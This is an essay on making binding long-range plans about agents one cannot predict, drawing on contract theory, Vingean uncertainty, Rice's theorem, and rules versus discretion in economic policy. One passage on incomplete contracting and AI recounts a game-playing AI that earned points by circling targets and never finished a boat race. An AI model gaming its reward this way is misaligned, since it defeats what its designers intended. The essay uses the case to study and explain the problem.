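# Can Humans Make Binding Long-Range Plans About Systems They Cannot Predict?

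## Commitment and the kinds of unpredictability

A long-range plan usually depends on something the planner will not control, such as a contractor, a central bank, a future parliament or a computer program. The planner sets terms now, and the other party acts under them later, in circumstances nobody has seen yet. Economists, logicians, political scientists and engineers have proposed many ways to make such terms hold, from contracts and constitutions to mathematical proofs. They disagree about how much a planner can secure this way, and some have argued that it is almost nothing.

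A homeowner hires a builder to replace her kitchen while she spends three months abroad. She is the principal, who sets the terms, and he is the agent, who acts under them. Their contract contains commitments, which are limits people accept now on what they may do later. He will finish by the end of June and leave alone the wall that holds up the bedroom, and she will pay the balance when the kitchen works. A commitment is binding if the person who made it will keep it even when they would then prefer to break it. In May another client may offer the builder twice the money, and in July, once the kitchen is finished, the homeowner might prefer to keep her cash. Whether either promise binds depends on the consequences of breaking it, such as a lost deposit, a lawsuit or a bad reputation in the town. The builder also has discretion, the freedom to make choices later based on what he knows by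 then, such as where the pipes run and which day the electrician comes.

Principal and agent can be one person at two dates, as when a guest hands over the car keys before the party starts.

### Three kinds of ignorance

The homeowner does not know where the pipes will run, because the builder understands plumbing and she doesn't. Her ignorance here comes from the builder's greater skill, which is why she hired him.

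She also cannot list everything that may happen. The old cupboards may hide a disused well that neither of them thought of when they signed. An event that the planner did not list is an unforeseen contingency, and thinking harder will not always reveal it. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of an eleventh-century reader with the blueprint of a modern air conditioner. That reader does not know some of the physical rules that make the machine work, and might not recognise it as a way to cool a room.

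The price of copper is different. Both parties know that it may rise or fall before June, but neither has odds that the other would accept. The economist Frank Knight separated such cases from ordinary gambles in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for chances that people can measure, as with dice or with fires across thousands of insured houses, and "uncertainty" for chances that they cannot, typically because the case is too unusual to group with others. Planners now use a broader term, deep uncertainty, for situations in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. For example, a city choosing the height of a sea wall can list a range of possible sea levels, but the odds of each level differ between climate models. Planners can then test a plan against many possible futures without first agreeing how likely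 each one is.

The kind of ignorance a planner has matters because a remedy for one kind may not work for another. Better statistics would help in the copper example but not in the well example, because nobody can assign odds to an event that nobody has thought of.

### Deep Blue

Chess isolates the unpredictability that comes from facing a more capable agent, because the rules fix every legal move and both players see the whole board. IBM's chess program Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4–2 in 1996 (Arbital, *Deep Blue*) and won the rematch by 3.5–2.5 in 1997 (*Chess and Informatics*, lecture slides). Its programmers could not have beaten Kasparov themselves, and they could not foresee its moves.

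If you knew exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play chess as well as Deep Blue by moving there yourself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalises this to say that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones where perfect play is out of reach. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who planned a sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence but never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story.

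The principle concerns prediction without the machine's help, since someone with enough paper and an enormous amount of time could work through the program's calculations by hand. It also fails in very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play.

Deep Blue's programmers knew how it chose moves because they had written the rule, which was to search ahead and prefer positions that lead to a win. They could therefore expect it to win games while having little idea how. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes this precise with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. An observer puts odds on Deep Blue's next move, and RandomBlue picks its own moves at random according to those odds. If there are twenty legal moves, giving each one 5% is enough to be well calibrated. The observer's forecasts for each move are the same for both players, yet the observer expects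 to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. When Deep Blue makes a move the observer thought unlikely, it has probably found something better than the observer saw, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

So we forecast the result from knowing how the player selects moves, not from the odds on the moves. This also deals with a puzzle in the essay *Belief in Intelligence*. A weak player would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster, but the belief that Kasparov is the better player still predicts who wins.

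Two observations in Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* suggest some caution about extending this beyond chess. First, an agent may be hard to predict merely because it searches where humans find it difficult to look, even if it is less competent overall, and then its surprises are no reason to expect a good result. Second, a novice who cannot imagine a chess program's moves still knows that it will not upset the board. The builder's actions are not limited in this way. The homeowner also has to infer the builder's aim, while Deep Blue's programmers specified its aim themselves, and this seems the weakest point in any analogy between the builder and Deep Blue.

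The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term *Vingean reflection* for deciding whether to rely on an agent whose exact actions one cannot predict. Logicians have since tried to build a formal theory of it.

### Popper and future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that our ignorance of the future rules out large-scale social planning. He argued against historicism, his word for the belief that scientific laws allow us to foretell history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, his argument starts from the observation that the growth of knowledge shapes human history. No scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results, so no society can predict what it will come to know, and therefore it cannot predict its own history. Anyone who plans for a whole society is planning partly around future knowledge that is not available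 now.

The middle step resembles Vinge's principle. Anyone who could predict the discovery in full would already have made it, just as anyone who could predict the move could play it.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this step is true only by definition, because Popper means by "future knowledge" whatever we do not know today. Similarly, a professor who tells a class that they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to is correct, but hasn't shown that the exam contains any such questions. The objection succeeds against Popper's claim to have a proof from logic alone. It does little to reassure a planner, though, because the article grants that the course of history will very probably depend on things that nobody knows now.

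A more useful reply is that a plan may require predicting only some property of the outcome. People in the early twentieth century foresaw television without knowing how to make a set. An engineer who posts a weight limit on a bridge need not foresee the lorries of 2050, only that someone will turn away those over the limit. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper as conceding that the argument does not rule out every kind of social prediction. He held that science typically makes conditional predictions (if this happens, that will follow), and that unconditional prophecies, such as the date of an eclipse, work only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. A plan can often rest on conditional predictions.

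Popper advised "piecemeal social engineering", in which planners pursue one specific goal at a time, watch for unwanted effects, and correct them. This is sensible when the planner will still be there to make corrections and the damage is reversible. People make many long-range commitments because one of those conditions doesn't hold.

### The good regulator theorem

Another argument against planning comes from cybernetics, the study of control. The argument is that controlling a system requires a model of it, and nobody can hold an adequate model of something more complex than themselves, so nobody can control such a system. The first premise relies on a theorem from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), but the theorem proves less than people often claim.

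The system is in a random state *S*, such as the weather outside a house. A regulator, such as a thermostat, gives a response *R*. Together they determine the outcome, *Z* = ψ(*R*, *S*), which here is the indoor temperature. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when it minimizes the scatter of outcomes. They measure scatter by entropy, *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), which is zero when one outcome is certain.

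A regulator is not optimal if, in the same state, it sometimes gives one response and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more likely would lower the entropy. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* works through a case with three equally likely states. A regulator that in effect tosses a coin in one of them gets the usual outcome five times in six and another outcome once in six, an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If it instead always gives the response that leads to the usual outcome, the entropy is zero. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single outcome in each state. Where several responses would produce that outcome, always using the same one does not raise the entropy. The whole theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows a fixed rule, *R* = *h*(*S*).

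"Every" in the title is too strong, since Conant and Ashby note that a needlessly complex regulator can be optimal without being a model. "Model" is doubtful too, because the rule *h* may give the same response in every state. The usual proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state perfectly. Finally, low variation in outcomes is a weak standard for success, because a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F would meet it.

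Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a broader result in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They call an agent a good regulator if there are starting states from which it and its environment never leave a chosen "good set". An observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend on the observer's interpretation as much as on the agent.

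None of this requires the planner to forecast anything. If the homeowner locks her study before she leaves, the lock works the same way whatever the builder does. She needs no model of his habits, but she does need to know that he can't open it. The theorem matters more when the right response depends on the state, as it would if he found the well. Then a person or a rule has to detect what has happened and respond to it, and the homeowner can't do this on the spot because she is abroad.

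### Rice's theorem

A planner who relies on a property of a design, rather than on particular moves, may be unable to tell whether the design has that property. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) proved a well-known negative result of this kind for computer programs. In its modern form, the result covers any property of what a program computes (as opposed to how its text looks) that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

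Even "adds two numbers" is such a property. The online discussion *Design Implement and Verify* describes a program that takes numbers *a* and *b* and runs some other machine for *a* steps. If that machine is still running, the program returns *a* + *b*; if it has stopped, the program returns *a* + *b* − 1. The program adds correctly exactly when the other machine never stops. A general test for whether a program adds correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm can do that.

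A designer can still choose a program she can check, rather than judge any program she is given. Rice wrote in the same paper that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". Programming languages with type systems use this freedom by accepting only programs whose structure makes certain errors impossible, though they also reject some harmless programs. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) describes this as trading flexibility for reliability.

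In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the reply to AI. They propose building systems from parts with proven properties, combined only by operations that preserve those properties. If a system always halts and takes inputs of a fixed length of *L* bits, one can in principle test it on all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs, although at 300 bits there are already more inputs than atoms in the observable universe. A design that needs less computation runs a judging function on each output and substitutes a harmless default for any output the function rejects. Every output then meets the function's criteria, but someone has to write a function that judges well, which Melo and colleagues admit is the main difficulty.

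The fixed input length makes a general test possible; halting alone would not be enough. The odd adding program halts on every input, yet no general test covers programs of its kind. Rice's paper closes by showing that the problem remains undecidable even when limited to functions with a value for every input.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, raises the harder objection that a check covers one fixed design. Once a system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can determine in general, from today's certificate, whether the next version will still be safe. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, this time to the rule by which the system changes, so the same reply is available, and designers can choose a rule that permits only changes they can check. Gumbau Mezquita answers that this makes the system less general,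 and no longer the open-ended one that people wanted. That seems right, but whether the loss of generality is acceptable depends on what the system is for.

A planner who cannot predict an agent's moves must know something else to bind the agent, and what she must know depends on the mechanism she uses. If the homeowner relies on the builder's deposit, she must know that he values the deposit more than the best job he could leave her for. If she relies on the June date, she must know that a court could tell a finished kitchen from an unfinished one.

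## Tying one's own hands, and how much discretion to leave

The builder's deposit is a precommitment, a step taken now that removes a later option or makes it less attractive. He loses the money if he leaves in May for the client who offers double. A precommitment can help when other people act on what they expect you to do. Without the deposit, the homeowner might have hired somebody else. It can also help when you expect your own wishes to change. Someone who chooses alone, and whose wishes stay the same, doesn't need one because he can always ignore an option he dislikes.

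Precommitment can remove an option that you later need. Economists have calculated the resulting loss in simple models and asked how a planner can give up some options while keeping others.

### Why fewer options can help

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but announces that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him, because the buyer would still gain by paying $19,000. Suppose the buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $16,001 would now cost him $21,001, more than the house is worth to him, so he would refuse it, and the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

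The buyer has to know roughly how low the seller can go, though he does not have to predict what the seller will say. If the seller would rather keep the house than take less than $17,000, the bet prevents a sale that both of them wanted. The seller must also be able to see the bet, or it only reduces the buyer's flexibility.

Schelling pointed out that the third party collects nothing if the sale goes through at $16,000, so the seller can offer him a small sum to cancel the bet. Betting with many people at once makes this harder. Another danger is that both sides commit themselves. If buyer and seller bargain by letter, and each signs a final offer before the other's arrives, they are bound to incompatible prices and there is no sale.

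Threats and promises are both hard to believe, because carrying them out usually leaves the person who made them worse off. Schelling's example of a credible threat is an insurance company's threat to sue after a car accident. A private citizen might well drop the case, but the company has to consider its reputation in future accidents. Union officials sometimes give up their own power to call off a strike by stirring up their members before a wage negotiation, so that management can see the officials would lose their posts if they accepted less than they had demanded.

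Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast while they sailed past the Sirens, and to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. He was guarding against his own later wishes, not trying to impress an opponent. The economist R. H. Strotz used this passage as the epigraph to *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He asked whether someone who makes the best possible plan for spreading a fixed stock of consumption over his life will follow it later, if he is free to reconsider and everything has gone as he expected. Strotz concluded that such a person usually won't.

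The reason is the way people discount the future. Suppose a man gives full weight to anything he enjoys today and half weight to anything he enjoys later, however much later. On Monday he compares a treat worth 10 on Wednesday with one worth 15 on Thursday. He values them at 5 and 7.5, so he plans to wait. On Wednesday he values them at 10 and 7.5, so he takes the smaller one. This change in preference between making a plan and carrying it out is called time inconsistency.

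Impatience alone doesn't cause the conflict. If the man had halved the weight with every day of delay, he would have preferred Wednesday's treat both on Monday (2.5 against about 1.9) and on Wednesday. Strotz proved that, in his model, a person who keeps reconsidering will always confirm the original plan only if he discounts at a constant rate, so that the weight on a pleasure *t* periods away is λ(*t*) = *k*<sup>*t*</sup>. A preference for a particular date doesn't cause the conflict either. Strotz could value champagne on 26 September because it was his birthday, and that reason would apply equally in March and in August.

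According to Strotz, a person who foresees the conflict can precommit, by making the later choice impossible or penalizing it. Or he can accept that he won't follow some plans and choose the best of those he will.

Strotz set aside risk and uncertainty. Without them, Ulysses loses nothing by having his crew tie him as tightly as they can, but if the ship caught fire, the tight knots would make it harder for him to escape.

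### Governments that cannot keep a good plan

A government can face the same difficulty even if its wishes never change. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a flood plain. Society would be better off with no houses there, but once people have built them, it is worth paying for dams to protect them. If the government merely announces that it will never build dams, people will not believe it. They will build houses, and the army's engineers will then build the dams. Patents raise a similar problem. Once an invention exists, the most efficient policy is to let everybody copy it, but inventors who expected this would have less reason to invent.

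In each case people decide what to do in the first period (*x*₁) partly by forecasting policy in the second (*p*₂). A policymaker with discretion chooses *p*₂ after *x*₁ is fixed, and so ignores the effect that people's forecast of *p*₂ had on *x*₁. Choosing the best policy at each date therefore gives the best overall result only if that effect is zero, or if a change in *x*₁ would not affect welfare.

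Kydland and Prescott stressed that nobody in this account is stupid or short-sighted. The policymaker considers the whole future at every step. The problem arises because nothing makes later policymakers take into account how expectations of their decisions affected what people did earlier.

Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that assumes people won't change their behavior in response to policy. Economists estimate how firms invest, and the government chooses the best tax credit given those estimates. Firms adapt to the new policy, the economists find that their estimates no longer fit, and the government chooses again. In one run, the economy improved for two rounds and then deteriorated, ending up clearly worse than if the government had left the credit alone. The loss was roughly equivalent to missing every target by 10%. In another run, the process never settled, and the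 swings grew with each round. Most runs did settle, but whenever they did, Kydland and Prescott could find a simple fixed rule that performed better. These results come from one model with parameters they chose, so they show that repeatedly adjusting policy this way can do harm, but not that it commonly does.

Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. They also suggested that changes to a rule take effect only after a two-year delay. They thought the same reasoning could lead a majority to accept constitutional limits on its own power to seize wealth, because people save more when they expect to keep their savings.

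Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, revived an older argument for rules, that some people who reach office will be misguided, greedy or short-sighted. In her model, a far-sighted and a short-sighted government take power at random. A well-designed simple rule restrains the short-sighted government a lot and the far-sighted one only a little, so it helps if the short-sighted kind is likely enough. The homeowner's contract similarly helps protect her if she is wrong about what kind of builder she has hired.

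### When the shock is larger than the temptation

Kydland and Prescott's argument for rules would apply even to a government that could predict every effect of its actions. Ignorance favors discretion, because a fixed rule prevents the government from responding to surprises. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, built a model small enough to compare the benefit of a rule with the loss of flexibility exactly. The illustration below follows the style of their model.

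People first form an expectation of inflation, π<sup>e</sup>. The central bank then chooses actual inflation, π, and society's loss is

*L* = π²/2 − (*b* + θ)(π − π<sup>e</sup>).

The first term is the cost of inflation. The second is the benefit of unexpected inflation, which can raise employment for a while or reduce the real value of government debt. The loss is negative when the benefit exceeds the cost. The number *b* is the usual temptation to inflate. The shock θ stands for events such as a recession or a war, which make unexpected inflation more or less useful than usual. It has mean zero and variance σ², and the bank sees it only after people have formed their expectations.

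Under a fixed rule of zero inflation, people expect zero and get zero, so the loss is always 0.

Under discretion the bank takes π<sup>e</sup> as given and minimizes the loss by choosing π = *b* + θ. People understand this and expect *b*, so the only surprise left is θ. The loss is then (*b* + θ)²/2 − (*b* + θ)θ, which simplifies to (*b*² − θ²)/2 and averages (*b*² − σ²)/2.

The fixed rule is therefore better only when *b* is larger than σ, that is, when the temptation exceeds the typical size of what the parties cannot foresee. If *b* = 2 and σ = 1, discretion produces an average loss of 1.5, and the bank should bind itself. If σ = 3 with *b* unchanged, discretion produces an average gain of 2.5, which the bank would lose under the fixed rule.

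A better rule seems to be π = θ. The bank would respond fully to shocks but leave out the constant *b*, so people would expect zero inflation on average. Barro and Gordon showed that this is the ideal rule in their model, with an average gain of σ²/2, which is 0.5 when σ = 1 and 4.5 when σ = 3. The rule also requires the bank to create deflation when θ is negative, even though zero inflation would be more pleasant at that moment. Deflation in those years keeps expected inflation at zero on average, which makes the surprises in the bad years possible.

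The rule fails if outsiders cannot observe θ. Suppose the true shock is 1 and people expect the bank to follow the rule. The bank would like inflation of 3, so it sets inflation at 3 and announces that the shock was 3, which nobody can contradict. People foresee this, raise their expectation to 2, and the outcome is the same as under discretion. No single year would expose the false announcement, but if the bank did this every year, average inflation of 2 would eventually reveal it.

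Even the fixed rule needs something to make the bank follow it. Barro and Gordon asked whether reputation would be enough, using a simpler version of the model in which nobody sees the shock in time to act on it. If people expect zero inflation, the bank gains *b*²/2 by surprising them. People then expect the discretionary rate for the next period, which costs the bank *b*²/2. The bank discounts that later cost by a factor *q* below 1, so cheating pays and nobody believes a promise of zero inflation. The lowest inflation rate the bank can credibly promise is *b*(1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*). With *b* = 2, this is about 0.1 when *q* = 0.9 and about 0.7 when *q* = 0.5, so a bank that cares less about the future, perhaps because of a war, has to promise higher inflation.

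Longer punishments would deter more, but Barro and Gordon could not say which length people would settle on. The mechanism also fails if everyone knows when the relationship will end, just as a builder who plans to retire after this kitchen has little reason to protect his reputation.

Reputation also depends on what people can see. Stokey discusses a result by the economists Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe about a central bank that can steer either the growth of the money supply or the exchange rate. If the bank can bind itself, it should use whichever instrument controls inflation more precisely. If it has only its reputation, it may do better to fix the exchange rate, even when this controls inflation somewhat less precisely, because the public can check an exchange rate directly. If it steers money growth instead, the public can mistake bad luck for cheating and will sometimes punish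 a bank that kept its word.

### Leaving some of the choice open

A planner can also limit discretion without removing it. In the inflation example, the bank could accept a cap. Outsiders would then need to observe only inflation, not the reason for it.

For simplicity, suppose the shock is either +σ or −σ with equal odds, and *b* is still 2. With σ = 3, a bank with full discretion chooses inflation of 5 in the bad years and −1 in the others. A cap of 3 lowers inflation to 3 in the bad years and does not change it in the others, which raises the average gain from 2.5 to 3.5. With σ = 1, the best cap is 0. The bank would choose higher inflation than that every year, so the cap has the same effect as the fixed rule.

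| Policy (average loss, *b* = 2) | σ = 1 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation fixed at zero | 0 | 0 |
| Full discretion | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Best cap on inflation | 0 | −3.5 |
| Inflation equal to the shock, if outsiders can see it | −0.5 | −4.5 |

Comparing *b* with σ therefore settles only the choice between a fixed rule and full discretion. With these two-valued shocks, a suitable cap always beats full discretion, and it also beats the fixed rule as long as *b* is less than about 1.4 times σ.

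Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, proved a general result of this kind about saving. A woman plans how to divide her money between spending, *c*, and saving, *k*. She will soon learn how urgently she needs to spend, measured by a number θ. Before she learns it, she wants to maximize θ*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*), where *U* and *W* are the values of spending and saving. When the time comes to spend, she will maximize θ*U*(*c*) + β*W*(*k*), with β below 1, because temptation makes her care less about her savings. Only she will know θ, so she can't sign a contract that allows her exactly the right amount in each case, as she could if a court or a bank could verify it. She can only decide beforehand which divisions of the money to leave available.

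Amador and colleagues proved that if θ has an upper limit, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings. Suppose θ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and β is 0.75. A tempted person with need θ makes the same choices as an untempted person with need θ/0.75. If her need is 1.2, she spends as if it were 1.6, which is above the upper limit. At that level the planner knows that part of the spending comes from temptation, and gains nothing by letting her spend more as θ rises further. The best minimum is somewhat stricter than this reasoning requires, and also binds some people whose spending a real need could explain.

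If needs are spread evenly over that range and both *U* and *W* are logarithms, their formulas put the floor at about 45% of her money. The floor binds whenever her need is above 0.9, which is 60% of the time. When her need is lowest, she saves 60% by her own choice. When it is highest, she would save only 40% under the plan she made beforehand, but the floor makes her save 45%. She accepts that loss because a lower floor would let her overspend more often.

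A floor alone is best only under a further condition. Let *F*(θ) be the probability that her need is below θ, and *f*(θ) the density at θ. Then *F*(θ) + (1 − β)θ*f*(θ) must rise with θ wherever the floor does not bind, so the density must not fall too steeply. With β = 0.75, a need 1% greater must be no more than about 5% less likely. If the density falls faster than that, the planner can improve on the floor by also forbidding a band of choices in the middle. People who would have chosen inside the band move to one edge or the other, and when lower needs are much more common, enough of them move towards saving to make the ban worthwhile. The condition holds for many common distributions, and for nearly all of them when temptation is weak.

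The upper limit on needs matters more for long-range plans. Amador and colleagues give an example with no limit, using the Pareto distribution, whose long tail makes extreme values fairly common. The best arrangement in that example is complete freedom if the tail is thick and no choice if it is thin. So to set a sensible floor, the planner must have some idea of the largest honest need that could arise, and an unforeseen contingency may create a larger need than any she considered.

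Where the theorem applies, a saver can easily put it into practice by placing part of her money in an account that she cannot open until later. The same mathematics covers citizens deciding how far to limit a government that values public spending more than they do, except that the floor on savings becomes a cap on spending.

### Shocks that last

Halac and Yared (2014) report in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks* that 80 countries had fiscal rules, such as debt or deficit limits, in 2009, up from seven in 1990. Amador and colleagues' result extends to many periods if each year's shock is independent of the last. But a recession or war often lasts into the next year, and Halac and Yared showed that this persistence changes the best rule.

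In one model, the government needs either a high or a low level of spending each year, and only the government knows which. Before it learns the answer it wants restraint, but afterwards it is tempted to overspend. If the need in one year is independent of the need in the next, the best rule chosen at the outset is also the rule the government would choose afresh each year. If the need tends to persist, the best rule has an odd penalty for heavy spending this year, which is a limit that is too loose next year.

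A loose limit next year is a threat to this year's government, which cares about next year and knows that its successor will overspend if it can. A loose limit does the most harm when needs are low. Because next year's needs will probably be similar to this year's, a government with low needs now minds a loose limit more than one with high needs. The threat therefore discourages a government with low needs from pretending that they are high, and no outsider has to verify the truth.

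The threat works only if people believe that next year's limit will really be loose. But when next year arrives, and before the government learns its new needs, it would rather restore a proper limit. In practice, governments can often change a fiscal rule before the coming year. A government that cannot rule out such changes has to use a simpler debt limit, which depends only on its current debt and last year's shock. Under the more ambitious rule, repeated high shocks can also weaken discipline so much in the long run that the government reaches the largest debt it could ever repay.

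Some governments break even simple rules. Halac and Yared mention that France and Germany abandoned theirs in 2003 without using a formal escape clause.

### Committing later

All of these models treat commitment as a decision made once, at the start, but a government that keeps its discretion this year can still adopt a rule next year. Federal Reserve bank economists Haubrich and Ritter (1996) calculated the value of this option in *Dynamic Commitment and Imperfect Policy Rules*.

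They used an inflation model close to Barro and Gordon's, in which the only available rule is zero inflation and the government sees the current shock before it decides whether to commit. In their main example the shock has a standard deviation of about 1. The rule is better on average, and a government that had to choose permanently between the rule and discretion would choose the rule in practically every state. For the current year alone, the rule is better whenever the shock is smaller than about 1.22 in either direction. But the government can wait, so it commits only if the shock is smaller than 1.02. It prefers discretion in about 30% of years, though the chance that it goes five years without committing is only 0.25%.

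Waiting before an irreversible step generally has value, and greater uncertainty makes it more attractive to wait before committing. When Haubrich and Ritter raised the variance of the shocks by 10%, the range in which the government commits shrank to 0.957 in either direction.

The 1996 version of Haubrich and Ritter (1995), *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, concludes that the option to wait favours discretion. The June 1998 revision restates the result, saying that the option and greater uncertainty both favour whichever regime is already in force. The published article, Haubrich and Ritter (2000), keeps this later wording, which is better because the earlier conclusion applies only to a government that has not yet adopted a rule.

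The difference comes from allowing governments to leave a rule as well as adopt one. Suppose both steps are difficult, as when a legislature must amend a constitution to adopt a rule and again to leave it. A government with discretion then waits for a clearly favourable moment to adopt a rule, while a government that already has one puts up with some bad years before abandoning it, because returning to it would also be difficult. For shocks of middling size, the right choice may be to keep whichever policy is already in place.

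Haubrich and Ritter saw this pattern in the American campaign against inflation from 1979 to 1982. The central bank changed its policy only when inflation reached nearly 9%, then kept the new policy until inflation had fallen to around 4%. One episode is weak evidence for the model, and the central bank might have persisted for other reasons.

Under the gold standard, governments promised to exchange their money for a fixed amount of gold. Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland had described this as a single rule with built-in exceptions for wars and financial panics, so a government that stopped paying out gold in wartime was still keeping its promise. Haubrich and Ritter thought it more natural to say that the United States dropped the rule during the Civil War and adopted it again with the Resumption Act of 1875, which set a return to gold by 1879. Either way, outsiders can easily tell whether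 a country is at war, so an exception for war is hard to abuse. An exception for any sufficiently serious emergency would cover more unforeseen events, but the government itself would usually judge whether an emergency was serious enough.

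## Contracts that cannot list every contingency

Governments on the gold standard could make an exception for war because everybody knew that wars happen, but the homeowner and her builder cannot make one for the disused well because neither has thought of it. Their contract is incomplete, meaning it doesn't say what each of them must do in some circumstances. Some economists have suggested that people in this position should agree on who will decide when something unlisted happens, rather than keep trying to list events. Others have replied that people who understand their situation well enough to see the problem could write a contract that avoids it.

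### Why contracts have gaps

Contracts leave out some events because nobody thinks of them, and others because a clause would cost more to draft than it is worth. Sometimes a clause would be useless because no court could apply it. For example, a homeowner and a builder may both see that the builder is working carelessly, while neither could prove it to a judge. Economists call such a fact observable but not verifiable, and much of the argument about incomplete contracts depends on that distinction.

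People also leave gaps on purpose. They may expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate then, or one party may keep quiet about a contingency because raising it would reveal something. Paying for measurable results may also draw effort away from work that can't be measured. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores will get more test practice and less teaching of creative problem-solving, so it may do better to pay a fixed salary.

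In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) collect these reasons why contracts are incomplete and argue that most also apply to AI. Designers often train a system with a reward function, a rule that scores what it does, but they cannot score every situation correctly in advance. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The system scored highly by circling around a few targets and never finished the race. A human mover whose contract covers only boxes would still walk around a vase, because courts and customs add implied terms to the written contract.

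### The hold-up problem

In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) illustrates the damage that gaps in a contract can do with a power plant that depends on the coal mine next door. The firms sign a long-term contract covering the quantity, quality and price of the coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and the firms cannot set a limit for each. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract may allow the mine to supply it.

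Suppose the plant's owner can install a boiler designed for this mine's coal. It costs 30 and adds 50 of value if the mine supplies coal with little ash. Once the boiler is in place, the mine's owner can demand a higher price for the cleaner coal. The 30 is already spent, so the two owners bargain over the whole 50. If they split it equally, the plant's owner gets 25, which is 5 less than he spent. He expects this and does not buy the boiler, so together they lose a net gain of 20. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

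The plant's owner only has to expect that something the contract does not cover will come up, and that the mine's owner will then have the stronger bargaining position. The plant's owner does not have to foresee that the problem will be ash.

If a court could check that the plant's owner had installed a suitable boiler, a contract could easily solve the problem. The mine's owner expects to gain 25 from the later bargaining, so she could pay him 10 in advance for a promise to install it, which would leave him 5 ahead and her 15 ahead. Hold-up is therefore a problem for investments that a court cannot verify. A judge can see where a power plant stands, but may not be able to tell how well its boiler suits one mine's coal.

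### Deciding who decides

Hart and Sanford Grossman began working on this problem in 1983, and John Moore later developed the theory with Hart. They defined the owner of an asset as the person who holds the residual control rights over it, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Parties can change who owns the assets even when they cannot improve their contract.

If the plant's owner buys the mine before he installs the boiler, he can order the mine's manager to supply the cleaner coal, and can replace a manager who refuses. He keeps the whole 50, so the boiler earns him 20.

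But the woman who used to own the mine and now manages it for him has lost the rights he gained. Suppose she could find a way of digging that saves 20, through effort she values at 12. If she still owned the mine, she would keep the 20 and come out 8 ahead. As an employee, she needs his permission to use the idea, and he can demand half the saving in return. She would get only 10 for her effort, so she doesn't bother. The sale is still worthwhile, because it loses this 8 but makes the boiler possible, for a gain of 20. If her idea would have saved 80 through effort she values at 50, the sale would lose 30, which is more than the boiler gains, and she should keep the mine.

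Control should therefore go to the person whose unverifiable investment matters more. The parties have to estimate what each investment is worth, but they don't need to list the events that might cause a dispute. The remedy fails if only the manager can run the mine, because the manager could then demand better terms from the new owner by threatening to leave.

Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny applied the same reasoning to prisons. Contracts between American governments and private prison companies cover food, hygiene, health care and much else, but leave important gaps on the use of force and the quality of the guards. A company can save money by hiring cheap guards, who may respond badly to violence. A government that runs the prison itself can forbid such hiring, but its wardens then have less reason to look for better methods. Hart and his coauthors concluded that the case for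 private maximum-security prisons is weak, and cited some evidence that private prisons are more violent.

Control can also change hands during a contract. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg studied investments in start-ups and found that control often depended on financial measures that a court could check. An investor might take over the board if earnings fell below a set level, while the founder of a successful firm kept control or gained more. Such a clause works even if no one predicted why the firm would get into trouble.

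### Formal and real authority

An employment contract also settles who decides, and leaves the decisions for later. Herbert Simon described it in 1951 as an agreement that lets a boss choose a worker's tasks within the worker's "area of acceptance". If the homeowner hired the builder by the week, she could have him paint, tile or dig as the need arose, but she could not send him onto the roof in a storm. She would not have to know in advance which task she would want, as long as he was willing to do any of them.

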